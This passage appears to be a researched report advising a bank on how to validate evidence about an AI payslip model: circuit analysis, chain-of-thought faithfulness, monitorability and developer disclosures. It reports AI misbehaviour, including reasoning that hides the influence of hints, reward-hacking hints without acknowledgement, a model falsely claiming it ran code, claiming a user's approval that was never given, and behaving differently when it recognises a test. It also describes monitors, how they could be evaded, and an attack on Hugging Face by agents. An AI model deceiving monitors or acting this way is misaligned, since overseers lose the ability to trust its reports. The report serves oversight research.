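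Small changes in these choices can greatly change the circuit. According to *Certified Circuits* (2026), an analyst who swaps the examples for others with the same meaning can get a substantially different circuit. When Makou and colleagues moved their threshold one step up or down, the size of their circuits changed by a factor of two or three. They also compared two automated search methods at equal circuit sizes. On the larger models, circuits from one method recovered 79% to 99% of the full model's accuracy, while circuits from the other recovered 2% to 15%.

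Analysts then test a circuit by disabling the rest of the model, and they must also choose which connections to keep. Most keep every outgoing connection of the selected components, including those the search rejected. In experiments by Makou and colleagues, this raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. A vendor that reports its circuit is "95% accurate" should therefore state which connections it kept.

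### Two studies of one small network

Researchers have reached conflicting explanations of a network far simpler than the bank's. Given two reorderings (permutations) of five objects, the network learned to output the single reordering that has the same effect as doing one after the other. Five objects have 120 possible orders, so researchers can test the network on all 14,400 pairs.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the network represents each reordering as a matrix (a grid of numbers), multiplies the two matrices and finds the answer from the product. Their evidence came from examining the network's weights and outputs and from removing parts of the network.

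Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the set-up and found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except in a trivial case. They concluded that each neuron responds to reorderings that share a feature, such as all those that send the first object to fifth place, and that the network combines many such clues to identify the answer. They argued that most of the earlier evidence fitted their explanation equally well, and they couldn't reproduce the rest. Their explanation also suggested that a particular change to the rule that turns a neuron's input into its output would help. When they made the change, the network's error fell, which the matrix explanation did not predict.

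In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, a third team, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), found that both earlier teams had described individual neurons correctly but had not worked out how the neurons combine to produce an answer. The third team's explanation includes both sets of observations. Later theory supports part of the first team's explanation. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved that training drives each neuron of a similar network towards a single type of matrix representation.

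Wu and colleagues also repeated the second team's experiments on a network that team's explanation could not fit. The results supported the same conclusion as before. Such experiments can therefore give strong evidence that an explanation is wrong, but an explanation that passes them may still be wrong.

Wu and colleagues used a stricter test for their own explanation. Someone who understands how a network works should be able to prove that the network is accurate without trying every input. They trained 100 networks and wrote a program that used their explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for each. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them, in about a third of the time needed to try every input. A similar program based on the second team's explanation guaranteed nothing for any network, but Wu and colleagues may have translated it into a program badly, so this is weaker evidence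 than it seems. They claim to understand only about half of the networks they trained.

Lan and colleagues use this dispute to argue that researchers need auditing standards, writing that the first two studies could not be compared because their methods were inconsistent. But both teams studied the same task in the same kind of network, and differed mainly in which patterns they looked for and which experiments they ran. The bank could therefore give two analysts identical copies of its model and still get two incompatible explanations.

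### What an auditor would check

Lan and colleagues give a ten-step example of an audit of a study that uses activation patching. The auditor first defines the behaviour and the hypothesis, then collects the model version, code, prompts, random seeds and metrics. Next, the auditor checks that the prompts are relevant and that no information from the test set has leaked into the analysis. The altered prompts should read naturally and still measurably change the model's behaviour.

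The auditor then checks that the metric fits the hypothesis and that the patches match the claim. For example, a claim about one attention head requires patching that head, not its whole layer. Next, the auditor records results for the normal and altered prompts and reproduces some of the original findings. Finally, the auditor repeats the analysis with other metrics, alterations, seeds and prompts, and reviews whether the evidence supports the causal claim, which includes looking for redundant components and components that work against the behaviour.

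Their medical example shows why reproducing a result isn't enough. In this fictional study, researchers claim to have found the components that a model uses to recognise signs of a heart attack in short patient descriptions. The auditors approve the prompts and the patches, and get similar results when they repeat the main experiments. They then notice that the researchers measured only the probability of the answer "urgent". When the auditors switch to the logit difference between "urgent" and "non-urgent", several important components have no effect or the opposite effect, and the central claim fails.

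In an invented example, a model gives "urgent" a probability of 10%, "non-urgent" 10% and all other words 80% before patching. After patching, the probabilities are 30%, 40% and 30%. The probability of "urgent" has tripled, but "non-urgent" is now more likely, so the logit difference (the natural logarithm of the probability of "urgent" divided by that of "non-urgent") has fallen from 0 to about −0.29.

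Lan and colleagues also recommend randomising the model and starting with models whose workings are known, as analysts do when they test feature attributions. The InterpBench benchmark supplies 86 partly artificial transformers with known circuits.

These guidelines are examples to start a discussion. Lan and colleagues want researchers to develop better ones on an open platform, where people could post replications, failed experiments and criticism at any time. They have not yet built a community of users, and they advise against trusting an audit system before people have tested it in practice. The ten steps set no limit on how much a claim can vary between settings before the auditor should reject it.

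### An experiment with 15,840 specifications

Mahale (2026) proposed such a limit in *Explanation Multiplicity*, a preprint dated 12 August, and tested a well-known behaviour against it. In this task, GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a bag to" with the right name, here "Mary".

Mahale varied seven choices: the discovery method, the replacement activation, the type of altered prompt, the metric, the threshold, the wording of the prompts and the random seed that selects them. Every option came from a published implementation. One of the seven discovery methods crashed because of a software library error, which left 15,840 specifications. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit and therefore a claim. The other 8,279 produced no circuit under a threshold rule that Mahale fixed in advance.

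A program then translated each circuit into a short statement of the kind a provider might put in its technical file under Annex IV of the AI Act. The main version gave the layers containing most of the circuit (early, middle or late) and the circuit's size (sparse, moderate or distributed). All nine combinations occurred. The most common was a distributed circuit in the early layers, which accounted for 41.1% of the statements. A sparse circuit in the late layers made up 28.5%.

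Mahale summarised the disagreement with a flip rate, the probability that two specifications picked at random give different claims:

F = 1 − Σ n(c) [n(c) − 1] / [N (N − 1)]

Here n(c) is the number of specifications that give claim c, N is the number that give any claim, and the sum runs over all claims. Mahale also proposed a rule for when a claim is "filable", meaning consistent enough to put in an official file. The share of specifications that give the most common claim must be at least 1 − α, where α is the tolerance for disagreement. With a tolerance of 20%, that share must be at least 80%.

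Suppose the bank's analyst tries ten specifications on the payslip model. Five place the circuit in the early layers, three in the late layers and two in the middle. The flip rate is 1 − (5 × 4 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 1)/(10 × 9) = 1 − 28/90, or about 0.69. The most common claim has a share of 0.5, below the 0.8 needed to pass. If eight specifications had given one claim and two had given another, the first claim would have passed, but the flip rate would still have been 0.36. A bank should report both the share and the flip rate.

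For GPT-2 small the flip rate was 73.2%, and the commonest claim's 41.1% fell far short of even the most lenient limit that Mahale tested, 80%. Agreeing on one choice in advance helped less than one might expect:

| What the specifications have in common | Pairs with different claims |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| Random seed | 73.1% |
| Discovery method | 70.2% |
| Replacement activation | 70.1% |
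| Metric | 59.4% |
| Circuit size, with size also left out of the claim | 27.1% |

In the last row, the claim is only about which part of the model contains the circuit, and the comparison covers only circuits with equal numbers of connections. More than a quarter of the pairs still disagree. In the median pair, the two circuits shared only 4% of all the connections found in either.

### How much weight the result can bear

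Mahale made the study easier to trust by making the plan public before the main experiment began and providing a separate script that recalculates the main figures from the raw results. But the study is a single-author preprint about one task on one small, old model. Mahale writes that the flip rate could be higher or lower in larger models.

The translation into legal statements is more doubtful. Annex IV does not mention layers, and no authority is known to have asked for them. Two analysts could disagree about layers and still agree that the model takes the pay period from the top line of the payslip, and that finding would be more useful to an authority. Mahale partly anticipated this objection with a second version of the statement for people affected by a decision, which starts with the part of the input that mattered. In its simplest form, this version allowed only two claims, but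 the flip rate was still 39.5%, and the most common claim had a share of 72.9%.

The losses were also uneven across the four metrics. Almost every specification that used one metric produced a circuit, while 78% of those that used another produced none. The first metric therefore accounts for 52% of the specifications that produced a circuit, instead of the planned 25%. The most common claim could have been different with a more even mix.

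Circuit size is the largest complication. A third of the surviving circuits had only 10 of the model's 32,491 connections, and more than a quarter had 10,000. Two analysts who agreed on the purpose of their work would be unlikely to choose such different sizes. The smallest circuits gave the right answer only about half the time, so a careful analyst might not accept them as explanations. The headline figure of 73.2% therefore probably overstates how often competent analysts would disagree.

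The 27.1% figure could be too low, however. Every circuit with 5,000 or more connections produced the same claim, because circuits that large spread across most of the model. Analysts usually want a small circuit, since a diagram with thousands of connections explains little. At each of the smaller sizes, the flip rate for the main version of the statement was between 34% and 58%.

When Mahale compared circuits of equal size, the circuits found by the method led to different claims in 27.5% of pairs, compared with 42.3% for circuits made of random connections. The method finds something real about the model, but often not enough to support a claim about where a behaviour takes place.

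### Can different circuits do the same job?

Disagreement between analysts would matter less if their circuits were interchangeable. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough for them to list every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations.

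The best evidence for interchangeable circuits comes from Makou and colleagues, who extracted 75 circuits from five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models belong to Pythia, a family of open research models. Each model had to copy a word from earlier in a sequence. For example, after "A B C D", some other words and then "A B C", the right answer is "D". Some tests used common words and others used rarer ones.

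Connections found with one set of words also worked on the others, even though the circuits for common and rare words looked different, as though the models handled them separately. In the four larger models, a core of connections shared by most of the word groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers also trained small transformers on an artificial task that required two different mechanisms, and their tests detected the difference. The tests could still have missed very small differences, or differences at a finer level than connections between components.

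Mahale tested this objection by checking which sentences each circuit got right. On average, two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of sentences. Raw agreement can mislead, because two circuits that are each right 95% of the time would agree on about 90% of sentences even if their mistakes were unrelated. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement. It is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is complete, and here it was 0.015. Mahale concludes that the circuits do not do the same job.

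The two studies are compatible because Makou and colleagues changed only the words, keeping the discovery method, metric and threshold the same for each model, while Mahale changed nearly everything. Analysts may well find interchangeable circuits if they follow the same procedure, but not necessarily if their procedures differ. Some of the lack of agreement in Mahale's study is also unsurprising because the smallest circuits had low accuracy, although kappa stayed below 0.05 at every size.

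Even if the circuits are interchangeable, the bank is limited in what it can claim. The vendor could say that its circuit is enough to read the pay period, but not that it is the only part of the model that does so. If the vendor tries to fix the misread payslips by altering the circuit, other parts of the model could still produce the mistake. Researchers have found that when they disable important attention heads, others sometimes take over their function.

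Mahale has planned a replication on Pythia-160m, a model about the size of GPT-2 small, but had not run it when the preprint appeared. The nearest evidence from larger models is in *CIRCUS* (2026), which used short factual prompts on models with one to two billion parameters and also found that different choices by the analyst led to different circuits. The models whose developers publish internal analyses are generally much larger, and these studies cannot show whether circuits in those models are more or less stable.

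There is reason to expect some instability at any scale. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), three of the researchers who studied the tiny networks point out that every method scores components on individual prompts, averages the scores over a limited set of prompts and then decides which components to keep. A component just above the threshold with one set of prompts can fall just below it with another. They add that a stable core of the circuit may survive while its periphery changes. Their measure would not detect this because it treats all connections as equally important.

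### What the bank should file

A single circuit diagram is weak evidence, so the bank should ask the vendor for every specification it tried, including those that produced no circuit. The vendor should choose the specifications before seeing any results and give a reason or a published source for each. Mahale's protocol also requires fixed, published code for translating circuits into claims, because the analyst could otherwise word each description to make the new circuit sound like the last one.

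Under this protocol, the company making the claim decides which specifications count as defensible, so it can raise the most common claim's share by trying ten specifications that hardly differ. It can also make the claim vaguer. "The model uses several layers to read the pay period" would probably pass at any tolerance but would be useless. The validator should therefore add some specifications and approve the wording of the possible claims in advance.

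The file should also show how often each component or connection appears across the circuits, as *CIRCUS* recommends. Makou and colleagues suggest keeping only the connections that appear in most repeated runs. An analyst has better grounds for a claim about a head that appears in nine of ten circuits than about one that appears in two, though the count depends on which specifications the analyst included.

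For the independent repeat, the second analyst should receive the model, the question and a set of test payslips, but not the first circuit or its settings. Rerunning the first analyst's code will reveal little beyond errors in that code. Once the second analyst has found a circuit, the validator can run both circuits on new payslips and check whether they give the same answers and make the same mistakes.

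Here is how the bank might record the payslip case, with invented results:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | Answering "monthly" or "weekly" for a payslip |
| Specifications tried | 12, chosen before the first run; settings attached |
| No circuit found | 2, both at the strictest threshold |
| Claims from the other 10 | Early layers 5, late layers 3, middle layers 2 |
| Commonest share and flip rate | 0.5 and 0.69; the bank's limit for the share is 0.8 |
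| Most frequent component | One attention head, in 9 of the 10 circuits |
| Independent repeat | Second analyst placed the circuit in the late layers and found the same head |
| Claim withdrawn | "The model reads the pay period in its early layers" |
| Claim filed | "Patching this head changed the answer on 83 of 100 test payslips" |

The filed claim is narrower than the vendor's diagram, but another analyst can check it directly by patching the same head on the same payslips.

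This work can take a lot of computing time. Makou and colleagues needed about 736 hours of GPU time (GPUs are the chips that run most AI models) for their main set of circuits, on models that are small by current standards. A bank that only wants to know how often its model misreads a pay period can run it on a few hundred payslips and count the errors, which takes less computing time. It needs the circuit only if someone wants to rely on a claim about the mechanism, for example that a repair to one component has removed the cause of the errors.

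## Can a language model's own account of its reasoning serve as evidence?

A language model can write an account of its reasoning that is much easier to read than a circuit diagram. Suppose the bank's payslip model reads a weekly payslip as monthly. Before answering, it wrote: "The amount is too high for one week's pay, so the pay period is monthly." A loan officer would find that reasonable. But the applicant's file also contains a branch's note that the customer is paid monthly, which the model's text doesn't mention. The bank has to find out whether the amount or the note led to the mistake.

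### Which text does the bank have?

The sentence about the amount comes from the model's chain of thought. The model produces each word partly from the words before it, so the chain of thought can affect the answer. The bank can see from it which figures and options the model worked through in writing, but can't use it to rule out other influences on the answer.

Users often see only a summary of the chain of thought. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) give two reasons why developers keep the original private: competitors could train their own models on it, and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. The bank can learn roughly what the reasoning covered from a summary. But if the summary doesn't mention the branch's note, the bank can't tell whether the note was missing from the original chain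 of thought or only from the summary.

An officer could also ask the model why it answered "monthly". The model generates a new text with that answer already in its input, so the reply isn't a record of how the model reached the answer. The bank can treat the reply as a guess about the model's behaviour and test it by changing the payslip.

Any reasons a model gives in its final answer tend to leave out a lot. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) planted hints in questions for 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download and which write out their reasoning before they answer. A keyword search found signs of the hints in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. A bank that saves only final answers therefore loses most of the text that could reveal a problem.

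### The hint experiment

To test whether a chain of thought is faithful, researchers need cases where they already know what influenced the answer. They create such cases by planting a hint. The bank's validator could do the same, with these invented results:

1. The validator runs the model on 100 weekly payslips, and it reads all of them correctly.
2. The validator adds a note to each file, "The branch has this customer down as paid monthly", and runs the model again.
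3. The validator picks out the payslips where the answer changed to "monthly". There are 40.
4. The validator counts how many of those 40 chains of thought give the note as a reason. There are 28.

The faithfulness rate is 28 out of 40, or 70%. The other 12 notes may contain a sensible reason, such as the size of the payment, so a reader would have no cause to suspect them.

Chen and others at Anthropic published the best-known results of this kind in 2025. They tested two models that are now old, and Young reports their finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answers 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

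Young's own experiment used 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint, all pointing to a wrong answer. One hint was a claim that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, and another was a claim that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs, and the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size made little difference. It was 79.4% for a supposedly stolen answer key but only 35.5% for the claim about an earlier conversation.

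For DeepSeek-R1, Young found a rate of 74.8%, almost double the earlier figure. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge (another language model) accepted a broader range of statements as acknowledgement, and the developer may have updated the model. The choice of judge can matter a great deal. For Qwen3.5-27B, two ways of judging the same texts gave 68.3% and 98.9%. The bank should keep the hints and the judge's instructions with the result, because nobody can interpret the percentage without them.

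A chain of thought can also mention a hint that had no effect. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) reports that the small model Qwen3-8B discussed the hint in about two thirds of cases, including many where a separate test found that the model had not relied on it.

### Hints inside documents

In most of these experiments the hint is part of the user's message, but the bank's payslip model is more likely to encounter a misleading note in an email or scanned file that it retrieves with a software tool. Gema, Rajani and colleagues compared these two placements on 15 open-weight models in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (August 2026).

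Each test gave the model information about a user's preference, such as a political leaning, either in the user's message or in a tool's output. The information either described the preference directly or consisted of raw emails, notes or browsing history from which the model had to infer it. When an answer followed the preference, the researchers checked whether the chain of thought recorded a decision to tailor the answer.

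All 15 models recorded that decision less often when the information came through a tool. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. They also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap.

These rates aren't comparable with Young's, because a passing mention of the preference did not count. A political preference also isn't much like a pay period, and the study left out the closed models that many companies buy. The study still gives the validator a good reason to plant the test notes inside scanned documents, where the bank's real notes would be.

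### Does the answer depend on the reasoning?

Another kind of test changes the chain of thought and checks whether the answer changes too. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, added mistakes to the chain of thought or paraphrased it. How much the models' answers depended on it varied by task, from heavily to very little. As models became larger and more capable, their reasoning became less faithful on most of the tasks.

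*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) describes tests that removed one sentence at a time from the written reasoning of 16 models answering simple sentiment and mathematics questions. For most general-purpose models, fewer than 18% of the sentences were necessary for the answer. Models depended more on what they wrote if they had been trained to reason through reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to produce more of whatever earns a high score. A low percentage does not prove that the written reasoning had no effect on the answer, because another sentence may contain the same information as the one removed.

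If a model can answer without writing anything, its written reasoning may only justify an answer it had already computed. Reasoning may be more reliable on harder tasks, where the model needs it to reach the answer. Even then, it can omit something that influenced the answer, as Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) found in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*. They counted written reasoning as necessary only if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the same answer without it. On a difficult medical diagnosis task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers that met this condition, but the reasoning almost never mentioned that influence.

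A model may need to write out one part of a task but not another. For example, it might have to convert laboratory values into familiar units in writing, then account for the patient's age without mentioning it. Similarly, the payslip model could add up several payments in writing but not mention the branch's note, even though the note affects its answer.

The words "at least" in the result come from a correction that the bank can use too. Some answers would have come out the same without the attribute, so the researchers subtract them:

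R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

Here p₁ is the share of runs that give the answer when the attribute is present, and p₀ is the share when it is absent. Suppose the validator reruns the 100 original payslips without the note, and the model answers "monthly" for 5 of them. Then R is (0.40 − 0.05)/0.40, or 0.875, so the note influenced at least 35 of the 40 answers. Only 28 chains of thought gave the note as a reason, so it influenced at least seven answers whose chains of thought did not.

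Bürger and colleagues tested four models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families, so larger models may behave differently. The researchers expect a model's account of its reasoning to become reliable when the influence takes many consecutive steps to work through, but have not tested this.

### Monitorability

Monitorability is how accurately a reader, called a monitor, can infer a particular fact about a model's behaviour. The monitor is usually another AI model. Faithfulness, by contrast, is whether the model's account of its reasoning reflects what it computed.

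A model's account of its reasoning can be good enough for one purpose and not for another. Suppose the branch's note caused the mistake, but the chain of thought attributes it to the amount. That explanation is unfaithful, but a monitor that also has the payslip can still detect that the model treated a weekly wage as monthly. It can't detect from the text that the note was responsible. Conversely, a model's written reasoning can match its computation but be in a shorthand that nobody can follow.

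In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose two measures that a bank could adopt. Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the text contains everything a person would need to reach the same output. A language model can score both, but the researchers say that developers also need tests on models that try to evade monitoring.

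OpenAI measures monitorability by having one model do a task and a second model, the monitor, answer a question about it. The question might be whether a planted hint influenced the first model's answer, which steps that model took, or whether it cheated on a programming task. The monitor receives only the chain of thought, only the actions and final outputs, or everything. Its score depends on the share of real cases it catches and the share of innocent ones it clears. If the two rates are multiplied, a monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% would score 0.72, while one that flags everything would score zero.

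OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published in September, says that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says this is mostly because Astra tends to write shorter, less informative reasoning. The gap mostly closed when Astra wrote more, although a few tests still showed a decline. OpenAI had earlier described its models' reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor".

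OpenAI adds that its concerns about evasion come largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring, and that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to break safety and security restrictions. The shorter reasoning matters more to a bank than the evasion does. A vendor could also shorten the payslip reader's reasoning by lowering its effort setting to save money, so the contract's update terms should cover that setting.

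### How much should the bank rely on it?

*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 position paper, describes reasoning text as a useful but fragile opportunity for oversight. It distinguishes a model's tendency to write out its reasoning from its need to do so. The need is a better basis for trust, because a model that can't solve a task without written steps has to show some of its work. If the payslip model needs written steps to add up six irregular payments, an officer can check the sum line by line.

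Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI also said its monitoring system would probably have caught the agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. The system was not running during the attack, so this is a judgement about what would have happened.

Sceptics base their case on the hint experiments, in which models left out influences on their answers, and on how developers may build future models. Researchers have already designed models that do more of their reasoning internally and write less of it down. According to media reports, Astra uses such a design, though OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all.

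Both sides have good evidence, and the bank's answer should depend on what it wants to prove with the text. If the chain of thought contains "the branch says monthly, so I will ignore the label", the bank has a strong reason to investigate. If the note doesn't appear in the text, its absence is only weak evidence that it had no effect. The bank can therefore use reasoning text to find problems, but it shouldn't use the text alone to rule them out.

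### Why training can spoil the text

Developers often train reasoning models by scoring their answers and strengthening whatever raises the score. Suppose the vendor also deducts points whenever the chain of thought relies on a branch's note. The model can avoid the penalty by not using such notes, or by using them without mentioning them. In the second case, the reasoning will look better while the mistakes continue, and the bank will have lost a warning sign.

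Scoring only the answers doesn't guarantee honest reasoning either. Chen and others found, according to Young, that when training rewarded models for exploiting hints, the models acknowledged doing so less than 2% of the time.

Developers can also grade reasoning text by accident. OpenAI did so with some of its models, then investigated and concluded that the effects were unlikely to be substantial. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* says that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused about deploying those models.

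Anthropic has accidentally trained against its models' chain of thought, their written reasoning, more than once, which can make that reasoning misleading. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that people might then see bad behaviour but wrongly believe it was unintentional. Later models could partly inherit the problem if developers use the affected models' reasoning to start training them. Redwood Research also notes that Anthropic's risk report relies little on monitoring reasoning text, so preserving it was not a top priority there.

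A bank can't tell from reading a chain of thought whether the model was graded on its chains of thought during training. It has to ask the vendor, and should also ask how the vendor checked, since both developers did this grading by accident.

### Asking the model to explain itself

An explanation is useful if it helps someone predict what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested the explanations of 18 models this way. In one task, a model judged whether a patient had heart disease and explained its answer. Other AI models then predicted its answer for a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

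gain = (a₁ − a₀) / (1 − a₀)

Here a₀ is the share of correct predictions without the explanation and a₁ the share with it. If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, they add 6 of the 20 points available, a gain of 30%. Across the 18 models, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those written by a different model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that models have some information about themselves that outsiders lack.

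However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and making it swerve into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

This study included explanations given both before and after the answer, so the results aren't limited to explanations requested afterward. The researchers reached the same conclusion using chains of thought instead.

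*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) found that the explanations given by four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, omitted some factors that substantially changed the models' decisions. At one stage of the experiment, at least 92% of the explanations cited expected value, which is too general a reason to distinguish one pattern of behaviour from another.

The bank can still use such an explanation to choose a test. If the payslip model's explanation cites the amount as a reason, the validator can lower the amount and run the model again. The bank can then file the result of that test as evidence.

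### What the report should record

Here is how the bank might record the misread payslip, again with invented results:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Text kept | Full chain of thought and final answer; no explanation requested afterwards |
| Summarised? | No; the vendor supplied the original text under contract |
| Graded in training? | Vendor says not intentionally; it has not said how it checked |
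| Model and settings | Payslip reader, version 2.1; medium reasoning effort |
| Reason given in the text | "The amount is too high for one week's pay" |
| Hint test | Note planted in 100 files; 40 answers changed; 28 chains of thought gave the note as a reason; judge's instructions attached |
| Control | 5 of the same 100 payslips read as monthly without the note |
| Other evidence | On this payslip, halving the amount left the answer at "monthly" in 10 of 10 runs; removing the note changed it to "weekly" in 9 of 10 |
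| Claim withdrawn | "The model misread this payslip because of the amount" |
| Claim filed | "Removing the branch's note usually corrects the reading of this payslip" |

The filed claim doesn't depend on the chain of thought, but the bank should still keep the text because it may help explain the one run in ten that came out differently. This model's chains of thought will contain applicants' personal data, so they need the same retention limits and access controls as the payslips.

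If the vendor supplies only summaries, the bank should write "summary only" in the second field and not base any claim on something being absent from the text. It should write "unknown" wherever the vendor won't answer.

The bank can also ask the vendor for the five kinds of information that Davies and Bearman recommend developers disclose. These are outside access to the original reasoning and relevant details of the model's design, how legible the text is, its results on several kinds of faithfulness test, the share of harmful behaviour that monitors miss, and how much the text helps monitors compared with seeing actions alone. Davies and Bearman reviewed the public disclosures of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and none of the three reported all five. At least one of them had disclosed each item, though, so a vendor can't easily claim that the information is impossible to provide.

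## What do developers of frontier models report about their models' inner workings?

Suppose the next version of the payslip reader runs on Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026. The bank asks the vendor about the model's inner workings, and the vendor forwards Anthropic's system card. The bank can't learn from the card how the model reads a pay period, but it could use the card to help judge whether the model behaves in use as it did in tests.

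In its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. A misaligned model acts against the intentions of its developer or users. Anthropic argues for this rating in a separate August 2026 risk report, which covers its wider case for the safety of its models. The card also says that external testing supported Anthropic's view of how far the model could speed up AI research, which a hurried reader could mistake for outside support for everything in the card.

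Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names two outside evaluators, Frontier Design and METR. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, worked unpaid, and Anthropic could review and edit its summary before METR approved it. METR had ten business days and used five tasks to judge the model's effect on AI research. It reached the model through an API, the interface programmers use to send prompts and collect answers. It states that its summary does not assess whether the model has particular alignment properties. The bank therefore can't use the summary as evidence about what happens inside the model.

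### Turning activations into text

Anthropic describes one internal analysis in detail in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. The analysis uses a natural language autoencoder, a tool that describes in English the model's activation at one word or part of a word.

The researchers started with transcripts that their monitoring had flagged as concerning. An investigator built on Claude read each transcript alongside the tool's descriptions of the model's activations, looking for places where the activations differed from what the model wrote or went beyond it. Claude then grouped the findings into patterns of behaviour, and people reviewed the groups.

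In one transcript, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that one strategy had won decisively "in my runs", although it had no way to run code. The tool's descriptions at those words included "never actually ran it in the session". In another transcript, a user had relied on the model for emotional support over many simulated months. The model behaved well, steering the user towards friends and a therapist, but the tool described the conversation at several points as a graded exercise, even though nobody had mentioned grading.

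Some of the other patterns affect how far written reasoning can be trusted. In one, the model reasoned at length about whether to take a harmful action, although the descriptions suggested it had already decided to take it. In another, it represented the user as having approved a step the user had never asked for. Anthropic concludes that the patterns match those in earlier models and that none indicates a significant misalignment concern.

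Three things limit what the bank can conclude from this. All the activations came from an early snapshot of the model, while most tests in the card used the final version, and later training may have changed the patterns. Most of the transcripts already looked bad, so nobody can tell from them how common a pattern is in ordinary use. Claude also did much of the investigating. In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts only 0.1 points out of ten more leniently when told that Claude had written them, but those tests would not reveal a mistake that the investigator and the model both make.

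The descriptions may be wrong. *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on the card for the earlier model Claude Mythos Preview, warns that a similar tool may invent content. According to the notes, repeated mentions of a concept count as solid evidence, but a tool with a systematic fault would repeat the same mistake.

In the browser game case, the transcript alone proves that the claim was false. The tool adds evidence that the model represented the claim as false while writing it. The researchers would have had to change that representation to find out whether it affected what the model wrote, and this part of the card reports no such experiment.

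### When a model recognises a test

Anthropic has since measured one of these patterns, models' awareness that they are being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use. Anthropic released the successors to those models on 9 November 2026 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the new card gives Mythos 5.2 a high score for test awareness on 43% of transcripts from an automated audit of its behaviour. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

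An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence connects the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. A lower score can mean that the model was aware of the test but that this awareness was not connected to anything it did. The share of transcripts in which the model recognised a test could therefore be higher than 43%.

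cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. The objection is fair. If the model recognised a test and refused a harmful request because of it, the audit makes the model look safer than it is. But if it decided that nothing was at stake and took a shortcut, the audit makes it look worse. Both transcripts would count towards the 43%.

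Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that both new models voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, and that Anthropic says this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. Anthropic still rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low. It relies on monitoring during training, internal transcripts and external testing as well as interpretability research, so a bank can't tell how much the interpretability research contributed to the rating.

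### Changing a representation and measuring behaviour

Researchers can estimate the missing effect by weakening the model's representation of being tested and running the same tests again. The technique is called activation steering, and a common version works like this:

1. The researchers collect two sets of prompts, some that look like tests and some that look like real requests.
2. They run the model on both sets and save its activations at one layer.
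3. They average each set and subtract one average from the other. The result, v = m(test) − m(real), is a direction that should represent "this is a test".
4. They check on new prompts that activations lie further along this direction for tests than for real requests.
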